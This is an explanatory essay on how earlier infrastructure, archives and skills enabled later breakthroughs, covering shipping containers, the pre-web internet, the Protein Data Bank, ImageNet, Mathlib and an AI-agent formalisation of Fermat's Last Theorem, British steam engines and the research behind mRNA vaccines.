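Bernhofen and colleagues tracked trade between pairs of countries in about 500 product groups from 1962 to 1990. They counted a pair as containerised once both countries had a container port or rail terminal. They compared trade growth in these pairs with growth in the others, controlling for anything that affected all of a country's trade, or all trade in a product, in the same years. Among 22 industrial countries, containerisation was associated with a 1,240 per cent rise in trade over 15 years. Across all 157 countries, the figure was 900 per cent.

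Those percentages cannot be the effect on total world trade, which grew only about 7.5-fold between the early 1960s and 1990. The study gives small and large flows of a product equal weight, and small flows can multiply easily. Of the 22 industrial countries, only the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had containers by 1967, and all but Iceland had them by 1972. Because the data come mostly at five-year intervals, the estimate for industrial countries depends heavily on the six pairs formed by those four, whose trade with one another may have grown for other reasons.

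Countries also chose when to adopt containers. In the worldwide sample, trade between future adopters was already growing faster than trade between other pairs, by about 35 per cent over the preceding five-year period. Growing trade may have led countries to build container ports, and the ports may also have increased trade.

A second comparison therefore set goods suitable for containers against goods that were not, using a classification that German engineers drew up in 1968. Among industrial countries that had adopted containers, trade in suitable goods rose 17.4 per cent more than trade in other goods within five years. This estimate is more credible because any other cause would have to have boosted trade in suitable goods in particular. It may also be too low, since faster ports and better railways helped other goods too. Using later American shipping records to remove doubtful products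 from the unsuitable group raised the estimated gain to 85 per cent after ten years, but in that version trade in suitable goods was already growing faster before containers arrived.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* attributes the 1,240 per cent figure to containers but omits the researchers' warning about cause and effect. Earlier studies point to a smaller role for transport. Bernhofen and colleagues cite one that found tariff cuts explained over three times as much of the growth in rich countries' trade as cheaper transport did, and another that found ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984 as fuel became more expensive. But freight rates don't capture all the benefits of containers, which also cut the journey between Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34 and greatly reduced theft. The effect on trade was probably substantial, but nobody has measured it well.

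### The internet before the web

The internet began as a way for researchers to share distant computers. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the first part, ARPANET, which carried its first message in October 1969 and linked four sites by the end of the year. Its builders leased lines from the telephone company, which had developed its network for speech.

Other networks followed, some using radio or satellites, each with its own rules. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for connecting them, which engineers developed into TCP/IP, a common set of rules for addressing data and passing it between networks. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Like the container's corner fittings, TCP/IP standardized how separate systems connected and left most other design choices to their owners.

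Many governments preferred a rival family of standards called OSI, and in 1990 the US government began requiring it in federal purchases of network equipment. But TCP/IP already had working software and a growing number of users, and OSI never caught up.

In 1986 the National Science Foundation opened a backbone, a set of long-distance links joining American research networks. According to Merit, which ran it, the backbone began moving to new lines in late 1991 and carried most of its traffic on them by June 1992. The new lines had about thirty times the capacity of the old ones.

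*Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) counted hosts, meaning computers with an internet address. The last two rows below come from later rounds of the same survey.

| Date | Hosts | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| August 1981 | 213 | |
| August 1983 | 562 | 62% |
| October 1985 | 1,961 | 78% |
| December 1987 | 28,174 | 242% |
| October 1989 | 159,000 | 157% |
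| October 1991 | 617,000 | 97% |
| January 1994 | 2,217,000 | 77% |
| January 1996 | 9,472,000 | 107% |

The number of internet hosts grew fastest between 1985 and 1989, as universities joined and few other people noticed. Some of this growth may be an artefact, because Lottor's source changed in 1986 from an official list of hosts to an automated search, which could not collect complete data until about 1988. Even so, *Internet Domain Survey* (Lottor, 1992) reported 992,000 hosts by July 1992, before most of the public had heard of the internet.

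### What the browser changed

Tim Berners-Lee built the first web server and browser in 1990 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, to help researchers share documents. CERN made the software free for anyone to use in April 1993. That year, a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures alongside text and soon ran on ordinary personal computers. Many of the same programmers then built Netscape Navigator, a commercial browser released in December 1994. Matthew Gray of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted about 130 websites in June 1993 and 23,500 two years later.

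The writer John Goodwin remarked in July 1993 that few members of the public, even those who knew computers, were on the internet, according to the history site Living Internet. About 14 per cent of American adults were online in 1995 and about half in 2000.

Most of what these new users needed was already in their homes. More than nine in ten American households had a telephone, and the share with a computer had risen from 8 per cent in 1984 to 23 per cent in 1993. People had bought the computers for games, schoolwork and word processing. To get online they needed only a modem and a subscription, much as AI chatbot users later needed only their existing internet connection. Several million people had also learned to use a modem through closed services such as CompuServe and America Online. Each service worked within one company's system, as Sea-Land's early boxes had, but by the mid-1990s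 these services were selling access to the web as well.

The number of hosts on the network had been roughly doubling every year since 1989, so the browser did not start the network's growth. Growth was somewhat faster after 1994, but much of the apparent suddenness came from steady exponential growth reaching large absolute numbers. Host counts miss some of the change because home users who dialled in shared a provider's pool of addresses. Use of the network changed far more abruptly. The web accounted for about 0.1 per cent of traffic on the academic backbone in March 1993 and had become the largest source by the spring of 1995.

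Commercial access widened in the same years, which makes it hard to isolate the browser's effect. The National Science Foundation had barred most commercial traffic from its backbone. Private companies built their own backbones in the early 1990s, and the Foundation closed its own in April 1995. Some evidence of the browser's effect comes from Gopher, a rival system of text menus from the University of Minnesota that ran on the same network. Gopher was more popular than the web for much of 1993. The web overtook it after Mosaic appeared, although Minnesota had also put people off by announcing fees for some users.

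Some simple way of finding documents would probably have spread across the internet in the 1990s even without the web. Mosaic and Netscape sped this up and drew in people who would not have tolerated text menus. The same browsers would have had little effect in 1985, when the internet had about 2,000 hosts and roughly one American home in twelve had a computer.

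## Data archives and shared libraries built up over decades

Machine learning has given some old archives a second use. Engineers train a model by showing it many examples with known answers and adjusting it until its own answers come close. Any large, consistent collection of solved cases can therefore become training material, even if people compiled it for another purpose. A shared library can also serve as a foundation, because later work can use its results instead of deriving them again. The Protein Data Bank and the image collection ImageNet served AI systems mainly as training material, while the mathematical library Mathlib served mainly as a foundation.

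### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal, can take a laboratory months or years. In the 1960s the few groups that had succeeded could share their results only by mailing punched cards or magnetic tape. At a symposium in June 1971, Walter Hamilton offered to house a common archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. According to *The data universe of structural biology*, Hamilton immediately flew to England and won the support of Olga Kennard, who ran a similar collection for smaller molecules. The founders announced the archive, called the Protein Data Bank, that October.

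The Protein Data Bank began with seven structures, and deposits were voluntary in the early years. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* reports 9,250 new structures in 2011 alone, more than in the first 25 years combined. The archive held about 170,000 structures by 2020, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, and it passed 175,000 in 2021.

*Enabling Breakthroughs in Scientific and Biomedical Research and Education*, an undated sheet from the Protein Data Bank's American data centre (RCSB PDB), puts the cost of replicating the archive at more than $23 billion. The centre has elsewhere assumed a cost of about $100,000 per structure. At that price, $23 billion would pay for about 230,000 structures, more than the archive held in 2021, and the 2020 archive would have cost about $17 billion.

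Researchers in the late 1960s already expected that a collection of known protein structures would help them predict unknown ones from the sequence of amino acids. But for half a century the archive was useful mostly for other work, such as drug design. Berman and Gierasch (2021), in *How the Protein Data Bank changed biology*, suggest that open access to structures has arguably mattered more to cell and molecular biology than PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Berman helped set up the archive, so this assessment is not neutral.

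Since 1994 researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a blind contest called CASP. Experimenters hand over the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published, entrants predict the shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction with 60 per cent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 92 within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 83.

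On the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the best entrant's median score was around 40 or lower in every contest from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant.

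AlphaFold 2 also needed an archive of genetic sequences. To predict a new protein, the program first searches genetic databases for related proteins, mostly from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to compensate for a change at the other. A neural network turns these patterns into estimates of how the positions lie relative to one another, and then into coordinates. One of the databases held about 2.2 billion sequences, which biologists had collected while cataloguing genes and microbes. DeepMind found that accuracy dropped markedly when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences.

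AlphaFold 2's accuracy depended less on the number of known structures than the size of the archive suggests. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt the program as an open version called OpenFold and retrained it on random samples of the data. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, it was nearly as accurate early in training as it was with the full set. With 1,000 chains, it was about as accurate as the first AlphaFold. The archive held 10,000 structures by around 1999, though these were less varied than a sample from the modern archive, and biologists then had far fewer sequences to go with them. Twenty more years of measurement helped, but a large share of the improvement came from the design of the network.

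### Labelled images and graphics processors

In the early 2000s, the standard collections for testing image recognition held only thousands or tens of thousands of pictures, in at most about 250 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building a much larger collection, ImageNet, in 2007. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton psychologists had been building since 1985 to study how people store vocabulary. The team found photographs through web searches and paid nearly 49,000 people, recruited through an Amazon website for small online jobs, to check what each photograph showed. ImageNet had 3.2 million images when the team presented it in 2009, and it later grew to about 14 million.

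ImageNet took only a few years to build, but the resources it relied on took longer. These were WordNet and the photographs that millions of people had put online for their own reasons. Unlike the founders of the Protein Data Bank, Li's team built its collection specifically to train and test computer programs.

From 2010 the team ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if none of the five was correct. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

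AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old. Yann LeCun had used a small network of the same type to read handwritten digits in 1989, but a large one needed far more arithmetic than an ordinary processor could do in a reasonable time. Graphics processors suited the work because they could do the same simple sums on many numbers at once. Chip designers had built them that way for video games, which have to calculate the colours of millions of pixels for every frame. Nvidia released software in 2007 that made its graphics cards much easier to program for other purposes. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in five or six days.

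Every entrant had the same 1.2 million training images, so the archive explains little of AlexNet's lead over its rivals. The Toronto team used additional ImageNet pictures for part of its winning entry, but its error without them was still only 16.4 per cent. But the archive's size mattered because AlexNet had 60 million adjustable values, and a network that large can memorise a few thousand pictures without learning anything that applies to new ones. Even with 1.2 million images, the team had to discourage memorising by switching off random parts of the network during training and by adding shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. On the older, smaller collections, the same network would probably have had a much smaller advantage.

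AI Impacts judged that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011. At that rate, the further fall of 10.5 points in 2012 would have taken about 4.4 years. It took one, which puts AlexNet about 3.4 years ahead, or about 4.9 if the trend is measured in percentage changes. Both estimates rest on a trend from only two contests, so a slightly worse result in 2011 would have made the jump look several times larger. AlexNet's effect on researchers is easier to establish, since nearly all the leading entrants had switched to similar networks within two years. By 2015 the winning error was down to 3.6 per cent, although the training set had not changed since 2012.

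### A library of checked mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura developed it from his debugging program and released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. A proof in Lean has to spell out steps that mathematicians normally skip, and it can rely only on definitions and theorems already written in Lean. In 2017 users therefore began a common library, Mathlib, so that each result had to be written only once. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Mathlib contained more than 270,000 theorems in over 2.2 million lines, written by more than 750 contributors.

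Mathlib was smaller than the libraries for two older systems, Mizar and Isabelle. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) counted 1.9 million lines in Mathlib, 3.7 million in Mizar's library and 4.8 million in Isabelle's main archive, though about half of the articles in Isabelle's archive concern algorithms. They think Mathlib suits current research because its contributors maintain it as a single structure. Reviewers read every contribution, and when someone improves a definition, the contributors repair whatever depended on the old one. This takes a lot of labour. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that mathematicians were producing new research faster than contributors could add it to the library, and that AI would have to help close the gap.

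Fermat's Last Theorem was an obvious test. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s, but the proof runs to several thousand pages if you include the earlier results it uses. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London received a five-year grant to lead a human project to formalise the proof, which means writing it in a language such as Lean. The project had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, without proving those results in Lean.

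In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (April 2026), Buzzard saw no path to a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029. AI systems could already translate some long proofs into Lean. In March, the company Math Inc had formalised a celebrated result on packing spheres in 24 dimensions in a week, using 200,000 lines. But Buzzard pointed out that in every such success the definitions were either simple or already in Mathlib. Fermat's Last Theorem needs many elaborate definitions that Mathlib lacked at the time, and each one can take people months to get right. When Buzzard asked an AI system to define a Hilbert modular form, one of the objects needed, its first two attempts were wrong and its third was nearly right. He challenged anyone who expected a quick solution to begin with a 1977 theorem by Barry Mazur, which has a 150-page proof.

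### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Dozens of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean on 7 August 2026 and finished on 17 August. They finished proving the part of Mazur's theorem that they needed on the fifth day, although that morning their shared plan had still allowed one to three more weeks for it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. Without automatically generated boilerplate, it has about 10.5 million lines, roughly four and a half times Mathlib's total. Lean and an independent checking program both checked the whole proof.

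The agents built on Mathlib's definitions and theorems throughout. They took the plan for the opening steps from Buzzard's project. Of the roughly 60,000 files in the proof, they adapted 106 from that project and from an earlier one that had proved the theorem for exponents called regular primes. The earlier work filled a gap, because the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, as Buzzard explained on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), and the smaller odd primes are all regular. The agents followed a published account of Wiles's proof from 1995 for the mathematics. They then wrote much of what Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and several other kinds of objects from modern number theory.

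The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The eleven days do not include these attempts, which supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. That is around 700,000 lines, or nearly a third of the size of Mathlib.

The later run succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform designed by a group at Columbia University. Large Lean projects normally keep statements and proofs together in shared files, so agents get in one another's way, and a change in one file can force the computer to recheck many others. The platform avoids this by storing each statement separately from its proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). An agent can prove a hard theorem by assuming several easier statements, which then become open tasks for other agents. The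 theorem counts as proved once they have all been proved. Each statement also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for existing results before writing their own.

The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the failed and successful attempts used the same model and differed only in the platform, but Anthropic's account does not include this claim. The Columbia group, DAPLab, also credits the shared map of dependencies with rescuing the project. Tianyi Peng, who leads the group's work on Prove2Me, is also an Anthropic researcher and ran the Fermat attempt, so neither account comes from an outsider. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison in which only the platform changed.

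Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and wrote that the result shows "essentially nothing" new about mathematics, because number theorists were already almost certain that the theorem was true. He was much more impressed by what it showed about formalisation. If agents could translate thousands of pages in eleven days, he expected them to begin checking new research as it appeared and to expose arguments that experts had taken on trust. Buzzard had received £1 million for five years of work and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The run produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that a customer would have paid $300,000 for them at the list price of a comparable model, although Anthropic's own costs would have been different.

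Buzzard's project is still unfinished, because he had also promised to add general definitions to Mathlib and to create a guide through the modern proof for human readers, and the agents' proof supplies neither. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the agents' proof with the published papers. The audit established no mathematical error, but many intermediate results covered only the special case that Fermat's theorem required. According to Claude's own assessment of the proof, published by Anthropic, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required changes to 26 per cent of the proof files.

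Other large AI-written libraries have some of the same weaknesses. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four of them with Mathlib and two smaller human-written libraries. One AI-written library, Tau Ceti, had nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. In the AI-written libraries, 14 to 37 per cent of definitions and theorems were marked private, which prevents other files from using them, against 1 to 4 per cent in the human-written ones. The AI-written proofs were also longer and contained more intermediate facts that could have been separate, reusable results. This last difference may reflect purpose more than authorship, because one-off proofs by Mathlib's own community share it. But those human proofs are rarely marked private, so purpose does not explain every difference. Line count is therefore a poor measure of how much an archive offers later users.

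### How much the archives explain

None of the three archives grew much in the period just before its breakthrough.

| Archive | Period | Growth of the archive | Change in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 2018–2020 | about 20% | Best median score on the hardest proteins rose from 59 to 87 |
| ImageNet contest | 2011–2012 | almost none | Best error fell from 25.8% to 15.3% |
| Mathlib | April–August 2026 | under 5% | Buzzard saw no path to a full proof by 2029, then agents completed one |

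The first growth figure is an estimate based on RCSB PDB's yearly rate of nearly 10 per cent. The Mathlib figure compares the 2.25 million lines Buzzard reported in April with the 2.36 million Asher and Pellegrino measured in a later version. Better models and methods and more computing therefore explain the timing of all three breakthroughs far better than the archives do.

The relative importance of computing and design differed between these cases. AlexNet depended heavily on computing, since its basic design had existed for decades before anyone could train so large a version cheaply. AlphaFold 2 used 128 cores of Google's specialised chips for a few weeks, a modest amount by the standards of a large company, so its design probably mattered more. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the contributions are hard to separate because the models had improved, the agents had a new way of coordinating,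 and Anthropic paid for a very large amount of computing.

The archives do more to explain why the breakthroughs were possible at all, and each deserves more credit the harder it would have been to replace. The Protein Data Bank deserves the most, because no model could have learned from structures that nobody had measured, and measuring even 10,000 of them again would have cost about $1 billion at the data centre's usual figure per structure. ImageNet deserves less, because a small team built it in a few years and another team could have done the same once the web had enough photographs.

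Mathlib's importance is harder to judge and may have changed quickly. In early 2026 its definitions largely determined which theorems AI systems could formalise. By August the agents were writing elaborate definitions themselves, fast enough to match Mathlib's line count in about two and a half days. With more time they might have managed without the library. But Mathlib contained much of the Lean code from which AI models could learn the language, and researchers had also turned it into training material. According to *FormaTheoria* (2026), one widely used dataset consists of 98,734 theorems and proofs extracted from the library. Even agents that rebuilt Mathlib from scratch would probably have relied on what earlier models and their developers had learned from the original.

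## Skills and research that were ready before demand arrived

Metalworking takes years to teach, whereas a data archive can be copied in a few hours. Eighteenth-century Britain had an unusual number of skilled metalworkers, and the builders of steam engines and textile machines hired them from workshops that made clocks, locks and cannon. The makers of mRNA vaccines also had a head start, because most of the components they needed already existed when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020.

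### Steam engines and the workshops that made them

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had the idea for his engine by about 1710. Steam filled an upright cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Air pressure above then pushed the piston down, tipping a beam that lifted a pump rod at its other end. According to a 1744 account cited in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020), Newcomen understood the valves and pump parts only imperfectly until about 1712, when metalworkers near Birmingham helped him get the engine to work.

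Every jet of water also cooled the cylinder, so reheating the metal used up much of the next charge of steam. The engine burned so much coal that it was profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel was very cheap. James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, realised in 1765 that he could condense the steam in a separate cold vessel and keep the cylinder hot. He patented the idea in 1769.

Watt's engine needed a much more accurate cylinder than Newcomen's did. Newcomen's builders sealed the gap around the piston with a layer of water, but this would have cooled Watt's cylinder, which had to stay hot. Watt's experimental engine of 1768 had a flimsy, badly fitting cylinder, and he made little progress until he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham in 1774. The ironmaster John Wilkinson, who also bored cannon, then solved the problem. Older boring mills carried the cutter on a bar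 supported at one end, so it sagged and followed any unevenness in the casting. Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through the whole cylinder and supported it at both ends. Boulton reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to about the thickness of a shilling. The first commercial engines started work in 1776.

Lack of money, as well as poor workmanship, contributed to the eleven-year delay. Watt's first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt, and Watt spent much of the time surveying canals for a living. Skilled workers were scarce even in Birmingham. Boulton and Watt delivered engines late, many of the engines were unreliable, and rival firms lured away their staff. The partners responded by making engines in a standard range of sizes and dividing the work into narrow tasks.

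Watt's engines had to be large because they used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. The force on a piston is pressure multiplied by area, so steam at 60 pounds per square inch needs only a sixth of the piston area that steam at 10 needs to produce the same force. Richard Trevithick and others built compact high-pressure engines soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, including some that ran on rails. Poor boilers limited their use. Makers riveted the boilers together from small iron plates and plugged the leaks with oatmeal or dung, and some boilers burst and killed people. Cornish mines, which paid high prices for coal, adopted high-pressure engines early in the 19th century, but textile mills found them economical only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s.

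### How little steam added before 1830

Water wheels remained a strong competitor to steam for more than a century after Newcomen's engine. They needed no fuel and cost about a quarter as much per horsepower to install. The figures below come from Crafts's 2003 working paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, and are shares of the combined total of steam, water and wind power.

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower | Steam's share |
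|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% |

Steam capacity grew by about 5 per cent a year from 1760 to 1830 and by around 6 per cent a year over the next four decades. The growth rate changed little, but for a long time total capacity was too small to matter much to the economy.

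Crafts estimated steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker in two parts. The first is the share of national income earned by steam engines, multiplied by the growth of steam horsepower per worker. Between 1800 and 1830 the share was about 0.4 per cent and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, so this part contributed about 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. The second part is the yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of the economy. This was roughly zero, because steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

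| Period | Stationary engines (percentage points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam raised output per worker by a total of only about 1 per cent over the seventy years to 1830, and by about 12 per cent over the next forty. The version that Crafts (2004) published under the same title also puts the peak in steam's contribution about a century after Watt's invention. The stationary engine's 85-year formative phase had ended long before then.

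The method leaves out any inventions that steam prompted in other industries. Crafts thinks these mattered little before 1850, because engineers had first developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. Steam spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton in 1800. The omission matters more after 1850, so a fuller estimate would probably date steam's contribution even later.

Fuel efficiency improved over the same period. By Crafts's figures, engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour just before Watt, 12.5 with Watt's design, 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth.

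### Mechanical skill in English counties

If steam did so little before 1830, something else must explain why Britain industrialised early. Kelly and colleagues argue that the explanation is its supply of people who could build and repair machines. The watchmaker John Kay helped Richard Arkwright develop his spinning frame in the 1760s, and an instrument maker in Warrington lent them a smith and a maker of watch tools. A 1799 insurance policy valued a textile mill's "clockmaker's work", meaning its machinery, at £950 and its power system at £350.

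To test the argument more widely, the researchers compared 41 English counties. They measured skill with the 1851 census, which lists occupations by age, taking men aged 60 to 69 and calculating the share from each county of birth who were mechanics or toolmakers. These men had mostly trained around 1800. Wages came from the pay of farm labourers in the 1760s. The researchers also estimated each county's access to markets, giving nearby counties more weight than distant ones. Leaving out a control for latitude, their main result for 1831 is

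log T = a + 2.0 log S − 6.1 log W + 0.8 log M

where T is the share of men working in textiles, S the share with mechanical skill, W the wage, M market access and a a constant. A county with 10 per cent more skilled men in its population had about 21 per cent more of its men in textiles, other things being equal. A county with 10 per cent higher wages had about 44 per cent fewer. The equation accounts for 70 per cent of the variation between counties. Coal, water power, literacy and the number of banks added almost nothing.

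With only 41 counties, the estimates are imprecise, and the coefficient on skill could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3. Still, the pattern fits the best-known reversal of the period. Gloucestershire dominated English woollen cloth in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and by 1851 West Yorkshire had replaced it.

It is harder to show that skill came before the mills. Men aged 60 to 69 in the 1851 census had turned 14 between about 1796 and 1805, a generation after Arkwright's spinning frame. Mills were already attracting skilled workers by then. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers. The census may also have listed some men as "mechanics" because they worked on textile machines. Watchmakers and gunsmiths, whose trades were older than the mills, were weak predictors of textile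 employment.

Kelly and colleagues therefore used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780 as an outside indicator of skill. They reasoned that fees would be lower where many masters competed for apprentices. With this indicator the coefficient on skill rose to 3.2, but its margin of error more than doubled. *The Last Crusade*, a blog review of the study, objects that the fees may not solve the problem, because early industry or overseas trade could also have increased the number of masters.

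Industries that changed little, such as shoemaking and woodworking, give the study better support, because skill did not predict employment in them. Skill did not predict employment in metalworking either, once the researchers allowed for coal and for the old metal districts of the West Midlands. They see the metalworking result as a sign that forging and smelting still relied on traditional skills. The evidence linking *mechanical* skill to industrial growth therefore comes mainly from textiles.

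Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) reach the same main conclusion in the version they published under the same title. Two replies to Mokyr's wider argument about skilled workers put demand first. Berg and Hudson (2021), in *Slavery, Atlantic trade and skills*, argue that growing markets in Africa and the Americas were the major cause of Britain's rise. Zahedieh (2021), in *Britain’s Atlantic slave economy, the market for knowledge and skills*, adds that Mokyr pays little attention to what created the demand for skilled people. Skill and demand could have reinforced each other. The cases of Newcomen, Watt and Arkwright show that useful skill existed before their machines, but industrial growth then produced much more of it. By the 1820s Manchester's textile trade had made the city the world centre for developing machine tools.

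### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen offers a rival account in VoxEU's *Why was the Industrial Revolution British*. He argues that British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used more energy and equipment and fewer workers. Suppose a machine costs 2,000 pence a year to own and run, and saves 200 days of work. At a wage of 12 pence a day, it saves 2,400 pence and is worth buying. At 8 pence a day, it saves only 1,600 pence and is not worth buying, however skilled the local mechanics are.

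Some of Allen's best evidence comes from France. By the late 1780s England had over 20,000 spinning jennies, simple hand-powered machines that spun several threads at once. France had about 900, although its government had promoted the machine since 1771. In the 1780s the French government also backed an English-style ironworks in Burgundy, which had ample money and experienced English engineers but failed because coal was too expensive.

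Critics have focused on Allen's wage data. Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, argues that London building workers did not earn the day rates Allen used for them. In the Economic History Society's *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, Stephenson puts their actual pay about 25 per cent lower, which would place London labourers towards the bottom of the range for the advanced economies of north-western Europe. Allen (2019), in *Real wages once more*, was not persuaded and thought any adjustment would leave England's position in the world much the same.

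For spinning, builders' pay matters less than the pay of the women who spun by hand. An earlier study by Humphries and Schneider found that these women earned little. Allen objected that many worked part-time, which would make their earnings look low. Humphries and Schneider replied in *Losing the Thread* with more than 1,500 new observations, and again found that spinners earned little, even compared with other women. They also pointed out that employers paid by the pound of yarn, so a spinner's hours did not affect the cost of her work. They found no rise in these piece rates that could explain the invention of the jenny in the 1760s.

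The county study also found that industry grew where wages were low. *The Last Crusade* points out that this does not necessarily contradict Allen, because wages and coal prices could have decided which country mechanised, while skill and cheap labour decided where within it. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* (Otojanov, Fouquet and Granville, 2023) supports Allen with British data from 1700 to 1914, which show firms adopting labour-saving technology in response to changes in relative prices. However, evidence about adoption over two centuries cannot establish why a few people invented particular machines in the 1760s.

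Allen's argument seems weak for the jenny and stronger for steam. By his figures, early engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and few places outside Britain had both deep mines to drain and fuel cheap enough to run such engines. Coal also has a role in the rival account by Kelly and colleagues, who credit it with supplying the cheap heat that supported so many metalworkers over centuries.

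### Four lines of research behind mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for one protein from a virus. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Karikó (2025), in *Developing mRNA for therapy*, counts sixty years from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first approved mRNA product.

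Researchers first needed a way to make mRNA to order. According to *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*, Krieg and colleagues did this in 1984, using an enzyme from a virus to copy a DNA template in a test tube. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA made this way into mice, whose muscle cells produced the protein it encoded. Investors remained cautious. *mRNA vaccines in disease prevention and treatment* says they worried mainly that mRNA broke down easily, was hard to get into cells, and could set off the immune system.

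Cells can treat RNA from outside as a sign of infection, which causes inflammation and reduces the amount of protein they make. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found that they could largely prevent this immune reaction by replacing uridine, one of the four building blocks of RNA, with pseudouridine, a slightly different natural form. Cells could still use the modified RNA to make protein.

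The history of delivery began with liposomes, tiny bubbles of fat that researchers created in 1965. *Vaccines’ New Era* dates the more refined four-component particle to 2001. Modern versions contain a lipid that gains a positive charge in acid, which lets it bind negatively charged RNA during manufacture. The lipid loses most of that charge in the blood. After a cell swallows the particle, the surrounding fluid turns acidic, and the lipid regains its charge and helps break open the compartment holding the particle. In 2018, patisiran, a treatment for a rare nerve disease, became the first approved drug to use such particles. It carries a different type of RNA, which switches a gene off.

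The last component came from research on coronaviruses. Their spike protein changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and the antibodies that block infection best mostly recognise the shape it has before fusion. By 2017 researchers working on MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, had found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a stiffer amino acid, held it in that shape. They could make the same change to the spike of a related virus without repeating the whole search.

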